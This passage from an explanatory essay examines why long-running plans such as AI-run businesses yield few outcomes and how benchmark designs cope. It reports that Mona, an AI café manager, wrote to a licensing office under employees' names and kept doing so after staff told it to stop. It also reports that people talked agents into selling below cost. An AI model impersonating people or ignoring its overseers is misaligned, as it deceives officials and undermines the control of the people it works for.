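# Feedback scarcity in long-horizon plans: why long trials yield few outcomes, how this limits learning by agents, and what researchers use instead

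## Plans, runs and outcomes: the basic ideas

Feedback scarcity is the shortage of results to learn from when a plan takes months or years to carry out. Someone who founds a company and runs it for a year and a half learns once, at the end, how the whole plan turned out. A second result takes another company and another year and a half. Trial and error works well for throwing darts or mending a bicycle, but it gives a founder very few trials, and the result of each one comes late.

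Researchers in management and expert judgement have worked on this problem for decades. It now also concerns AI developers who build agents, which are programs in which an AI model takes actions, usually through software tools, to pursue a goal. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, observe that the short tasks at which agents have become proficient, such as fixing a reported fault in a program, have clear goals, take little time and give the agent almost immediate feedback. Running a company may also have a clear goal, but the work goes on for months and the results come late.

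### A company run for 72 weeks

Suppose that an AI agent runs a small software company for 72 weeks. Each week it makes one decision: it raises the price, buys advertising, hires a support team, or leaves things alone. At the end of week 72 somebody reads the bank balance, and that figure is the agent's score. (The set-up is a stripped-down cousin of the simulated startup in CEO-BENCH, which lasts 500 days.)

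A *run* is one attempt at a plan from start to final result, in this case the whole 72 weeks. The *outcome* is the result by which people finally judge the run, here the cash. A record month in week 30 may be very useful information, but it is not an outcome, because a company can still go bankrupt in week 50.

The *horizon* is the length of a run, counted either in decisions or in calendar time. The company's horizon is 72 decisions, or about sixteen and a half months. Researchers usually write H for the number of decisions. A run can be long by one count and short by the other. A chess program may make 72 moves in a few seconds, while a saver who picks one pension fund at 30 and collects at 65 has made a single decision with a horizon of 35 years.

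A *policy* is the rule or model an agent uses to choose its actions. It can be as crude as "raise the price by 5% after any month of growth", or as complex as a large neural network that takes the full accounts as input every week. Developers want to improve the policy, but a run is only a sample of what it does. An agent can finish rich in one run and broke in another under the same policy, because customers, rivals and the wider economy behave differently each time.

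Last, the *feedback delay* is the time between a decision and the first evidence of its effect. Suppose the agent raises the price in week 10. Subscribers pay monthly, so the first wave of cancellations shows up around week 14, a delay of four weeks. The effect on the final cash figure remains unknown until week 72, 62 weeks after the decision. Delays also vary within a run. In Chen and colleagues' simulated company, revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days to weeks, and the effects of mistakes appear later still, when customers leave and the company's reputation drops.

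### Few outcomes, late outcomes, uninformative outcomes

People who say that long plans give poor feedback may mean any of three problems, and fixing one often does not help with the others.

People who call feedback scarce may mean that outcomes are few. One run gives one cash figure, however many decisions the agent makes. An owner with enough money could get ten figures by starting ten companies at once and putting a copy of the agent in charge of each.

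Those ten figures would still all arrive in week 72. This delay is a separate problem, and it forces everyone to act before they have the results. The owner must decide in week 40 whether to put in more money, and by the time the result arrives, the market that produced it may have changed.

It is also hard to tell from the final outcome which decisions mattered. Suppose the company starts with $1 million and ends with $1.4 million. That result reflects 72 decisions, many of which depend on each other. For example, the advertising in week 20 worked only because the support team from week 12 could handle the new customers. Luck also affects the result. If a rival collapsed in week 40, the final figure would have gone up almost regardless of what the agent did. Credit assignment is the task of working out which decisions caused a good or bad result.

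Lucky successes probably harm learning more than unlucky failures do. *Learning in a noisy world*, a plan for experiments on how people learn to negotiate, predicts that people will recover more easily from a good choice that happened to fail than from a bad choice that happened to succeed. The researchers proposed to test this prediction on 800 participants. It is plausible, because a manager whose bad idea made money has little reason to look at it again.

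Other activities show that the three shortages really are separate:

| Activity | Few outcomes? | Late outcomes? | Unclear which decision mattered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the company for 72 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bidding in a one-off auction | Yes | No | No |
| Testing one drug on 5,000 patients over five years | No | Yes | No |
| Playing thousands of fast chess games by computer | No | No | Yes |
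| Fixing a program that has good tests | No | No | Mostly no |

In the coding task, the agent reads a description of the fault, edits a few files and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right answers. The tests pass or fail within minutes. If they fail, the agent can restore the files and start again from exactly the same point, which no company can do. A failing test also tends to show which part of the code gave the wrong answer, which helps the agent find the mistake. At ten minutes per attempt, an agent working around the clock would complete over 72,000 attempts in the time the company takes to produce one cash figure.

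This makes feedback on software work look somewhat better than it is. Tests check only what their writers thought to check. Code that passes today may also turn out to be very hard to maintain two years from now, so feedback on maintainability takes a long time to arrive.

### Training an agent and evaluating one

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model through repeated attempts at a task, using a reward for each attempt. The model starts with some policy, perhaps a poor one, and its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ. A scoring program gives each attempt a number, the reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actions in the better attempts a little more likely and those in the worse attempts a little less likely. This cycle often repeats thousands of times. Nobody has to tell the model the right action, but it has to learn about the task from differences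 between scores. For the company, the obvious score is the final cash, which gives one number every 72 weeks.

Evaluation, unlike training, leaves the agent's policy unchanged. An investor who wants to know whether a finished agent can run a company lets it complete some runs and looks at the cash figures. Too few runs make the investor's estimate unreliable but don't affect the agent. When training produces too few outcomes, however, the agent learns little, or learns to repeat whatever happened to coincide with good luck.

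Both activities use up outcomes, and it is hard to use the same outcomes for both. Training changes the policy, so earlier runs measure the old policy rather than the new one. If a developer trains twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the most cash, that version was probably lucky as well as good, and the developer needs fresh runs to find out how good it is. Those runs take an afternoon for coding tasks, but another 72 weeks for the company.

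### How organisations learn from rare events

Firms, armies and hospitals had this problem long before AI developers did. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn from infrequent events. They argued that organisations learn more from their limited history by attending to more aspects of an event, interpreting it in more than one way, and thinking through events that nearly happened or might have happened. The last method explains the "or fewer" in the title, because an organisation can try to learn from something that never took place.

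The idea suits aviation safety because accidents are rare. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) states, "Learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely." The note adopts March's advice to treat a single incident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. People with different expertise or cultural backgrounds can each interpret the story, and investigators can break it down into many micro-events. Applied to the company, this would mean that one run contains much more than one cash figure, including lost customers, a negotiation that went badly, and perhaps a week when the company came within a few thousand dollars of bankruptcy.

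Ten interpretations of one event still rest on a single event. March and colleagues recognised this, and described organisations as balancing the need to agree on an interpretation against the need to get it right. They did not claim that the methods they observed would reliably produce valid knowledge or better performance. According to a later paper, *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, people who face a rare event see much of it as peculiar or external, which suppresses learning. They respond to the uncertainty with wishful thinking, reliance on prior beliefs and playing to audiences. For example, a board that already admires its chief executive can easily blame a bad year on the economy.

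How much researchers can learn from one run depends partly on how they think of rare events. *Experiencing the Improbable* distinguishes two views. The first treats a rare event as a matter of probability, which people usually calculate from how often the event occurs. The second treats it as an occasion for making sense of something unique. Researchers need more than one run to estimate how often an agent goes bankrupt, but they may learn a good deal about how it went bankrupt in a particular run from the records of that run alone.

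Late outcomes cause a further problem in organisations, because people learn from quicker feedback instead. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, a review of research on decision-making in firms, describes reinforcement, in which people repeat what brought rewards and avoid what brought trouble, as the basic mechanism of organisational learning too. The review credits Levinthal and March with the point that such learning is short-sighted, since feedback that comes soon and from nearby in the organisation tends to be more salient. If a company cuts its support staff, the saving appears in the next monthly accounts. Customers who leave because nobody answers their questions do so later, and are hard to distinguish from those who leave for other reasons. A manager who learns from whichever result comes first will therefore learn to cut support.

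### When experience produces expertise

Psychologists came to the same problem by asking when to trust people with long experience. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) describes Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind learning environments, which give accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked ones, where feedback is absent or biased. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting. Meteorologists know a lot about how weather systems develop, have plenty of current data, and soon find out whether it rained.

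His best-known example of a wicked environment is the ward of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. He had plenty of feedback, and it seemed to confirm his hunches every time. An environment can therefore be wicked even when outcomes are plentiful, because learners whose own actions produce the outcomes can draw the wrong lesson from them.

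Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later version of the distinction, which compares the setting where people acquire information with the setting where they use it. The environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they do not. Long plans can have this mismatch too. For example, what the agent learns about prices in its first spring may apply to customers who have mostly left by the second.

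*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for skilled intuition. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Gary Klein had studied experts who judge well, and they agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree. First, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens next. Second, the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some of them detected life-threatening infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

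People can develop skill even when chance affects the outcomes. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment, since better play reliably improves the odds even though any single hand can go wrong. But a poker player gets feedback from thousands of hands. Kahneman was worried about finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on some short-term tasks but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term judgements. They usually become overconfident, because success at the short-term tasks makes them feel sure of their long-term judgements as well.

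Experts also can't tell from how confident they feel whether their judgments are accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could foretell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling stayed just as strong. Kahneman and Klein similarly argue that when business books celebrate leaders for bold decisions made on gut feeling, many of those successes owe more to luck than to genius. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

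Statistical formulas can judge better than experienced people, but building one for long plans would also take many outcomes. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat human judges in about half the cases and did worse in only eight. Formulas do well where cues are weak because they apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein say that building one requires, among other things, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. The company's final cash may be a reliable measure of success, but a body of similar cases would require many completed runs in a market that stayed much the same throughout.

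## Why a long trial yields so few outcomes

To estimate how many outcomes a year will bring, divide the number of runs under way at once by the length of a run in years:

outcomes per year = parallel runs ÷ run length in years

The company's 72 weeks are about 1.38 years, so a single company yields 1 ÷ 1.38 outcomes a year, or roughly 0.72.

| Set-up | Parallel runs | Run length | Outcomes per year |
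| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company | 1 | 72 weeks | 0.72 |
| Ten companies | 10 | 72 weeks | 7.2 |
| One shop, judged when its three-year lease ends | 1 | 3 years | 0.33 |
| One agent fixing programs around the clock | 1 | 10 minutes | 52,560 |

An owner who wanted 100 outcomes a year would have to keep about 140 companies going.

These are long-run averages. Instead of getting a batch of results in week 72, the owner could start a new company every week and get one result a week from week 72 onwards. But the owner would then have to run 72 companies at once, and each result would still be about a plan that began 72 weeks earlier.

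Bankruptcies make early counts misleading because failed runs finish first. If a company runs out of money in week 20, its outcome is known then, while a healthy company's outcome is another 52 weeks away. An owner who checks in week 40 and looks only at finished runs will see nothing but failures, even if nine out of ten companies are doing well.

The owner can get more outcomes only by shortening the runs or doing more of them at once, and both are hard.

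### Calendar time

Faster AI does little to shorten a run. An agent that spends ten minutes on each weekly decision works for 12 hours over 72 weeks. The rest of the time passes while customers try the product, new staff learn their jobs and invoices fall due. An agent a hundred times faster would work for about seven minutes, and the run would still take 72 weeks. A simulator can skip the waiting, but it has to simulate the customers too.

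The owner could also stop each run at week 12 and get six times as many results, but they would be about a different plan. Twelve weeks is long enough to see the savings from cutting the support team, but probably too short to see most of the customers leave.

### Why 72 decisions are not 72 samples

Each week of a run starts from whatever the earlier weeks left behind, so the agent's 72 decisions and the 72 weekly figures in the accounts don't provide 72 independent data points.

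Statisticians have a rough formula for how much information such a series contains. Suppose that each week's revenue has a correlation of ρ with the week before, and that the correlation fades steadily as the weeks get further apart (ρ² at two weeks, ρ³ at three). Then n weeks give about as precise an estimate of average revenue as

n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

independent weeks would. With ρ = 0.5, the 72 weeks are worth 24 independent ones. A subscription business keeps most of its customers from one week to the next, so ρ = 0.9 is more realistic, and then the 72 weeks are worth about four.

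Even that overstates the evidence about how well the agent runs companies in general, because all 72 weeks share one product, one founding team and one stretch of economic history. More weeks from the same company would not vary these.

### Running many companies at once

Running trials in parallel yields more outcomes, but it is expensive when each trial is a real business. Andon Labs is a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI named Luna, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Rent over the full lease comes to $270,000. Ten such shops would cost $2.7 million in rent, before wages and stock, and would yield an average of 3.3 outcomes a year.

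Andon Labs seems to have concluded that it can't run enough trials by itself. In September 2026 it opened a research preview of the platform behind its businesses, so that other people could hand companies over to agents. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the company as saying this would allow many more real-world experiments than it could ever run itself. Because these businesses would differ in trade, budget and owner, researchers could learn a good deal from them about AI managers in general, but less about any one kind of business than they would from the same number of identical shops.

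More runs also put more outsiders at risk. Andon Labs employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reports, so a bad manager can't cost them their wages. Suppliers and officials have no such protection. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that such experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. Mona, the AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name. After staff told it to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A licensing office that can deal with one such applicant might not cope with a thousand.

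Companies in the same market also affect each other's results, an effect statisticians call interference. Suppose the owner starts ten copies of the software company in one city. They bid against each other for the same advertising and undercut each other's prices, so all ten may fail where one alone would have done well. Spreading them over ten cities reduces this problem, but a recession would still hit all ten in the same year.

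Novelty also distorts the results of the first AI-run shop. *On Running a Real Business*, posted on Andon Market's website 13 days after the shop opened, acknowledges that some customers came because they were curious about the AI, and that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease. The fiftieth AI-run shop in San Francisco would get few such visitors, so the first shop's early sales are a poor guide to the sales of later ones.

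### No resets

A shop manager can't go back to an earlier point as a coding agent can, because leases, contracts and reputations last. For example, Mona, an AI managing a café, signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract instead of looking for the cheapest supplier, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026). Many Swedish suppliers had asked for BankID, a digital identity that an AI cannot hold. Even if Mona or a better replacement model learned to compare suppliers a month later, the café would still be bound by the contract.

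Without resets, nobody can find out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. If the owner could return the company to week 10 a hundred times and raise the price in only fifty of those runs, the difference in average final cash between the two groups would show what the price rise was worth. The real company goes through week 10 once, so the owner sees the result of only one choice.

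However, researchers can replay a single decision. News Anyway reports that after Luna recommended dismissing a worker, Andon Labs gave the same scenario to seven leading AI models. Such a replay takes few resources and shows how the models' choices differ, but not which choice would have been better for the shop, because it leaves out the staff, the customers and the following months.

### The model changes before the result arrives

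Rivals, prices and tastes change during a long trial, whether the manager is a human or an AI. An AI manager also goes out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in 2026 that the median leading model had held the top position for about seven weeks. At that pace, a new model would take the lead about seven times during a one-year trial and about ten times during the company's 72 weeks.

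The owner can either keep the original model to the end or switch to better models along the way. If the owner keeps it, the result reflects a single model, but one that few people would still choose. If the owner switches, the company will probably do better, but its final cash will reflect several policies, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

Andon Labs has switched models during both trials. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April, according to SFist (2026), and by July it was running on Claude Fable 5. Mona began on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partway through. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders had said they would bring in new models as developers released them. Switching is sensible for keeping a business going, and it may be the only reasonable course for a demonstration of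 what current AI can do, but it means that neither trial will end with a result for any one model.

### Trials of AI managers so far

*Project Vend* (2025) describes the earliest of these trials, in which the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for only about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment, but the agent had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The trial was a single run that lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job.

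In the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and made many other changes. The agent got software to track customers, and machines opened at a second site in San Francisco and in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes the profits to new models and new tools. It also reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal mistakes.

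The improvement looks real, but it is hard to say what caused it. A better model, better software and customers tiring of the tungsten joke could each account for part of the gain. Anthropic notes that the phases were not clearly separated because it kept changing the set-up throughout. It also reports profits for all the locations combined, so the machines can't be treated as separate runs of one policy.

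The results of trials this small depend heavily on who the customers are. Andon Labs also supplied the hardware and software integration for an AI-run vending machine that Wall Street Journal reporters tested. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, and the machine went bankrupt. Anthropic's machines might also have gone bankrupt if those reporters had been their customers.

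Andon Market is a much bigger undertaking, in which Luna had $100,000 and instructions to make a profit, although the founders said they did not expect the shop to be lucrative. It opened on 1 April 2026 and lost $13,000 in its first weeks, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, and it closed for three days because Luna had not scheduled any staff. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By its own estimate, the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even, as bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports. Business Today (2026) said the shop was reportedly profitable, which does not fit these figures. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, visited in September and found $60,000 left and revenue far below the fees for using the AI model.

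The café in Stockholm opened on 18 April with a budget of a little over $21,000. In May the news agency AP reported that it had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left, having spent much of the money on one-time setup costs. By August the café had spent about $38,000 against revenue of $9,000 under its first model, according to פוהורילס (2026), in *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet. The original budget and revenue total only about $30,000, so somebody has probably put in more money. If the trial had been set to end when the cash ran out, it would already have produced its outcome, a bankruptcy.

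The Stockholm café run by the AI Mona was still open in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the token costs match or exceed the revenue. AP had found no clear end date for the experiment, and Andon Market's lease lasts until 2029. After more than half a year of work and well over $100,000 in commitments, the two businesses have produced many interim figures but no final outcome.

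### What a single shop can show

One run is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. In its first week of ordering, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Before these trials, a developer might have doubted that a capable model would do this, but now knows to check for it. Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled setting for finding ways agents fail, not as a commercial venture.

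Some failures appear only in long trials. Luna, an AI store manager, wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened and later lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the problem continued for months until Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, also stresses that Luna had forgotten its own rule. An afternoon's test would probably have missed this failure, because the policy would still have been in Luna's recent context.

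Press reports give much less information about how often such failures occur, because journalists write about the eggs and not about the sensible orders for bread and milk, however many there were. Andon Labs could count both kinds of order from its logs and calculate an error rate for ordering at this café, with this model and these suppliers.

One shop is not enough to measure an agent's success rate, meaning the share of similar shops that would make money under that agent. An agent that always fails could produce a single loss, but so could one that usually succeeds and was unlucky. There is also no identical shop run by a human for comparison. An experienced retailer might also have lost money on Union Street, with rent at $7,500 a month.

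It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the agent. Staff at Andon Labs prompted the search that led to the dismissal, reviewed the decision and carried it out. One of the shop's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store," and compared Luna to an AI with a checklist. If the shop eventually makes a profit, the clerks may be responsible for a good part of it.

### Field experiments on human-run firms

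Economists who study management have avoided some of these limits by starting with existing firms. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues randomly chose which of 17 Indian textile firms would receive intensive consulting. Fourteen plants in 11 firms received a month of diagnosis and then four months of help adopting better practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Six plants in the other six firms received only the diagnosis. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the others, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants.

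Seventeen firms is a very small sample, and the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty are unreliable at that size. Bloom and colleagues therefore also used permutation tests, which calculate how many of the 12,376 ways to pick 11 firms out of 17 would show a difference as large as the real one if the consulting had done nothing. Weekly production records from before and after the consulting made the comparison within each plant more precise. But the records still covered only 17 firms, so 17% is best read as an estimate with a wide margin of error.

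The design had three other advantages. The firms were alike, they were too small a part of India's textile industry to affect each other's prices much, and weaving changed little during the study. An experiment with AI managers would have at most the first two.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial. The researchers randomly assigned 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive either an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, or a standard business guide. After five months, they detected no average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained about 15% from the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. Both figures are less certain than the overall result because each is based on only part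 of the sample.

By the formula above, 640 firms over five months yield about 1,500 results a year, some 2,000 times as many as the single software company. Otis and colleagues could run a trial this large because the businesses already existed and their owners kept making the decisions. The trial therefore provides little evidence about an AI that runs a firm by itself, and five months of sales and profit do not show how a business eventually turns out. It also measured advice from a model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and nobody knows how much of the result carries over to the models of 2026.

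## What three or five runs can show

A simulated company can produce an outcome in minutes rather than 72 weeks. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), twelve AI models each ran a startup for a simulated year, and a run took between 3 and 70 minutes on average, depending on the model. Yet researchers who build such simulations usually report only three to five runs per model, about as many outcomes as an owner would get from a handful of real companies.

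In another simulation, CEO-Bench (Chen and colleagues), the model runs a software company. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes it the finance chief of a consumer lender in a simulation called EnterpriseArena. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies compete in one market. In Vending-Bench 2 (Andon Labs, 2025), the model runs a vending machine.

| Simulation | Simulated length | Runs per model | Seeds | API cost per run |
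| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | 3 | 1 | $1.19 to $348 (best runs) |
| YC-Bench | 1 year | 3 | 3 | $0.41 to $86 (averages) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | 5 | – | – |
| EnterpriseArena | 11 years | 5 for most models | New noise in every run | – |
| CEO Arena | 500 days | 24 | 3 | – |

A *seed* is a number that fixes a simulator's random events so that researchers can replay the same conditions. The API cost is the fee for using the model.

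Even the number of runs can be unclear. Han and colleagues describe their results as averages over five runs, but they report a 50% survival rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which five runs cannot produce. The spread in that model's scores is consistent with two runs, one of which survived.

### One survival in three runs

The company in CEO-Bench starts with $1 million, and the score is its cash after 500 days. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one of its three runs with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

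One survival in three runs gives an estimated survival rate of 33%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. This interval is the range of true rates, meaning rates over thousands of runs, that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were 0.8%, at the bottom of the interval, three runs would include at least one survival only 2.5% of the time. If it were 90.6%, at the top, they would include no more than one survival only 2.5% of the time.

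Textbooks usually start with a simpler formula: p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed rate in n runs. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these intervals are too narrow for small samples and recommends alternatives such as Bayesian intervals. The Bayesian column below assumes that every survival rate was equally likely before the runs began.

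| Survivals | Simple formula | Exact interval | Bayesian interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 3 | −20% to 87% | 1% to 91% | 7% to 81% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 29% to 100% | 40% to 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 28% to 99% | 36% to 96% |

The simple formula gives impossible rates in two of these rows. In the other, it gives no uncertainty, which wrongly implies that three survivals prove a model can never go bankrupt.

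Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose one model survives all three of its runs and another survives none. If the models were equally good and three of the six runs survived, all three would belong to the same model 10% of the time. Researchers usually require this probability to be below 5%. This is the most extreme result possible, so by this test (Fisher's exact test), three runs per model can never establish a difference in survival.

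Five runs per model can show that one model is better than another, but only if the results are close to five successes against none. Han and colleagues write that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, significantly outperformed a version more than forty times its size. The small model survived four of its five runs and the large one survived one. Equally good models would differ by at least this much about 21% of the time. The gap in their average scores is stronger evidence, since a t-test gives a probability of about 4%. But eleven models make 55 pairs, and a couple of those would probably differ this much by chance.

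Small samples can still support some conclusions. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt by day 59 in all three of its CEO-Bench runs, while Qwen 3.7 Max lasted all 500 days in each of its three. Few people would need a formal test to believe that Qwen does better in that economy. Claims about the models as a group are also better supported than any ranking, because they draw on all 48 runs. Across the 16 models, 25 runs ended in bankruptcy, and none made as much money as a simple rule-based program that made no model calls during the run.

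### Ranking by the best run

Chen and colleagues use each model's best run for their main results. If any of the three runs avoids bankruptcy, they take the one with the most cash, and otherwise the one that lasted longest. They also publish the cash curves of all three runs and the number of bankruptcies, so a reader can compare the best run with the others.

| Model | Cash in best run | Bankruptcies | API cost of best run |
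| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | $265 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | $153 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | $348 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 | $67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 | – |

Scoring agents by the best of three runs rewards variance. Suppose one agent always finishes with $2 million, while another finishes with $6 million a quarter of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt. The second agent averages only $1.5 million, but it has a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of succeeding at least once in three runs, so it would usually rank above the first.

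In CEO-Bench the rule probably did little harm to the ranking of the top three models, which would keep their order if a bankrupt run counted as zero. Claude Fable 5 would average between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, because its second surviving run ended somewhere between zero and $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol would average $3.8 million, and Claude Opus 4.8 at most $1.6 million. An owner who could not afford a bankruptcy might still prefer Qwen 3.7 Max, although it lost nearly two-thirds of the starting money even in its best run.

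The rule-based program, which finished with $15.8 million, also benefits from selection, because Chen and colleagues tried a range of settings for it and reported the best.

Measures that require success in every trial have the opposite bias. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports that only four of 15 models running a simulated import shop preserved their starting capital in every trial. A model with a 90% chance of preserving its capital in any one trial would have a 73% chance of doing so in all of three trials, but only a 35% chance in all of ten. More runs make one excellent result more likely and a perfect record less likely, so neither measure allows a fair comparison between models with different numbers of runs, whereas an average does.

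### One seed is one economy

All the main CEO-Bench runs used seed 42, so they all take place in the same version of the economy. A model's three runs still differ, because the model's choices are partly random and a small difference in week 2 can become a large one by week 60. But if that version of the economy happens to suit cautious companies, cautious models will look good in all three runs, and adding more runs on the same seed would not correct for this.

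The uncertainty in a model's average score has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between seeds ÷ number of seeds) + (variance between runs on the same seed ÷ total number of runs)

More runs on one seed reduce only the second part. Suppose final cash has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $2 million between seeds and $3 million between runs on the same seed. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general.

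| Design | Typical error in the average |
| --- | --- |
| 3 runs on one seed | $2.6 million |
| 100 runs on one seed | $2.0 million |
| 3 runs on three seeds | $2.1 million |
| 100 runs on 100 seeds | $0.4 million |

Three runs on three different seeds show almost as much about how a model does across economies as a hundred runs on one seed. The study by He and colleagues used three seeds with one run on each, which is better for this purpose than three runs on one seed. Han and colleagues drew new noise for every run of their simulated lender, but the interest rates, growth figures and industry trends followed the same historical path each time. The recession therefore came at the same point in every run, and a model that happened to raise money just before the recession would look far-sighted every time.

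*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in question-and-answer tests. Several questions about one passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends treating such questions as a cluster, and found that this can make the standard error, the typical error in an average, more than three times as large. By the same reasoning, CEO-Bench's three runs form a single cluster, and one cluster is not enough to estimate how much clusters differ.

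However many seeds researchers run, an error bar across them also leaves out the effect of changing the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory. Chen and colleagues used a minimal harness for most of their results. When they switched Claude Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, two widely used harnesses, both models acted less often and earned less.

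### Ninety-three runs per model

Researchers can calculate in advance how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose that one model survives 50% of the time and another 70%, which would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a manager. The researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equally good models (the significance level), and they want an 80% chance of detecting the real difference (the power). With 60% as the average of the two rates, the number of runs per model is

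n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The required number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| Survival rates to tell apart | Runs per model |
| --- | --- |
| 50% and 90% | About 20 |
| 50% and 70% | About 93 |
| 50% and 60% | About 390 |

If every run cost as much in API fees as each model's best CEO-Bench run, 93 runs would cost about $14,300 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $24,700 for Claude Fable 5 and $32,400 for Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing the top two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, would cost about $39,000. The actual cost would probably be somewhat lower, because runs in which the company goes bankrupt end early and use the model less.

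That is a lot for a university group but not for a company that develops leading models. Some simulations are also much cheaper. At the average costs that He and colleagues report, 93 runs of each of their twelve models would cost about $14,400 in total, compared with about $460 for the three runs of each that they carried out. Running the cheapest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, 93 times would cost only $38. So when models are inexpensive, researchers stop at three runs more out of habit than because of cost.

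The same comparison with real companies would take 186 of them, 93 for each model. If each rented a shop at Andon Market's $7,500 a month, the total rent for one year would be $16.7 million, before wages and stock. That is over 400 times the cost of the simulated comparison. An owner who could afford to run only two companies at a time, one per model, would need 93 years.

Survival is a crude measure, and final cash contains more information. For results that roughly follow a bell curve, the number of runs per model at the same significance and power is about

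n = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

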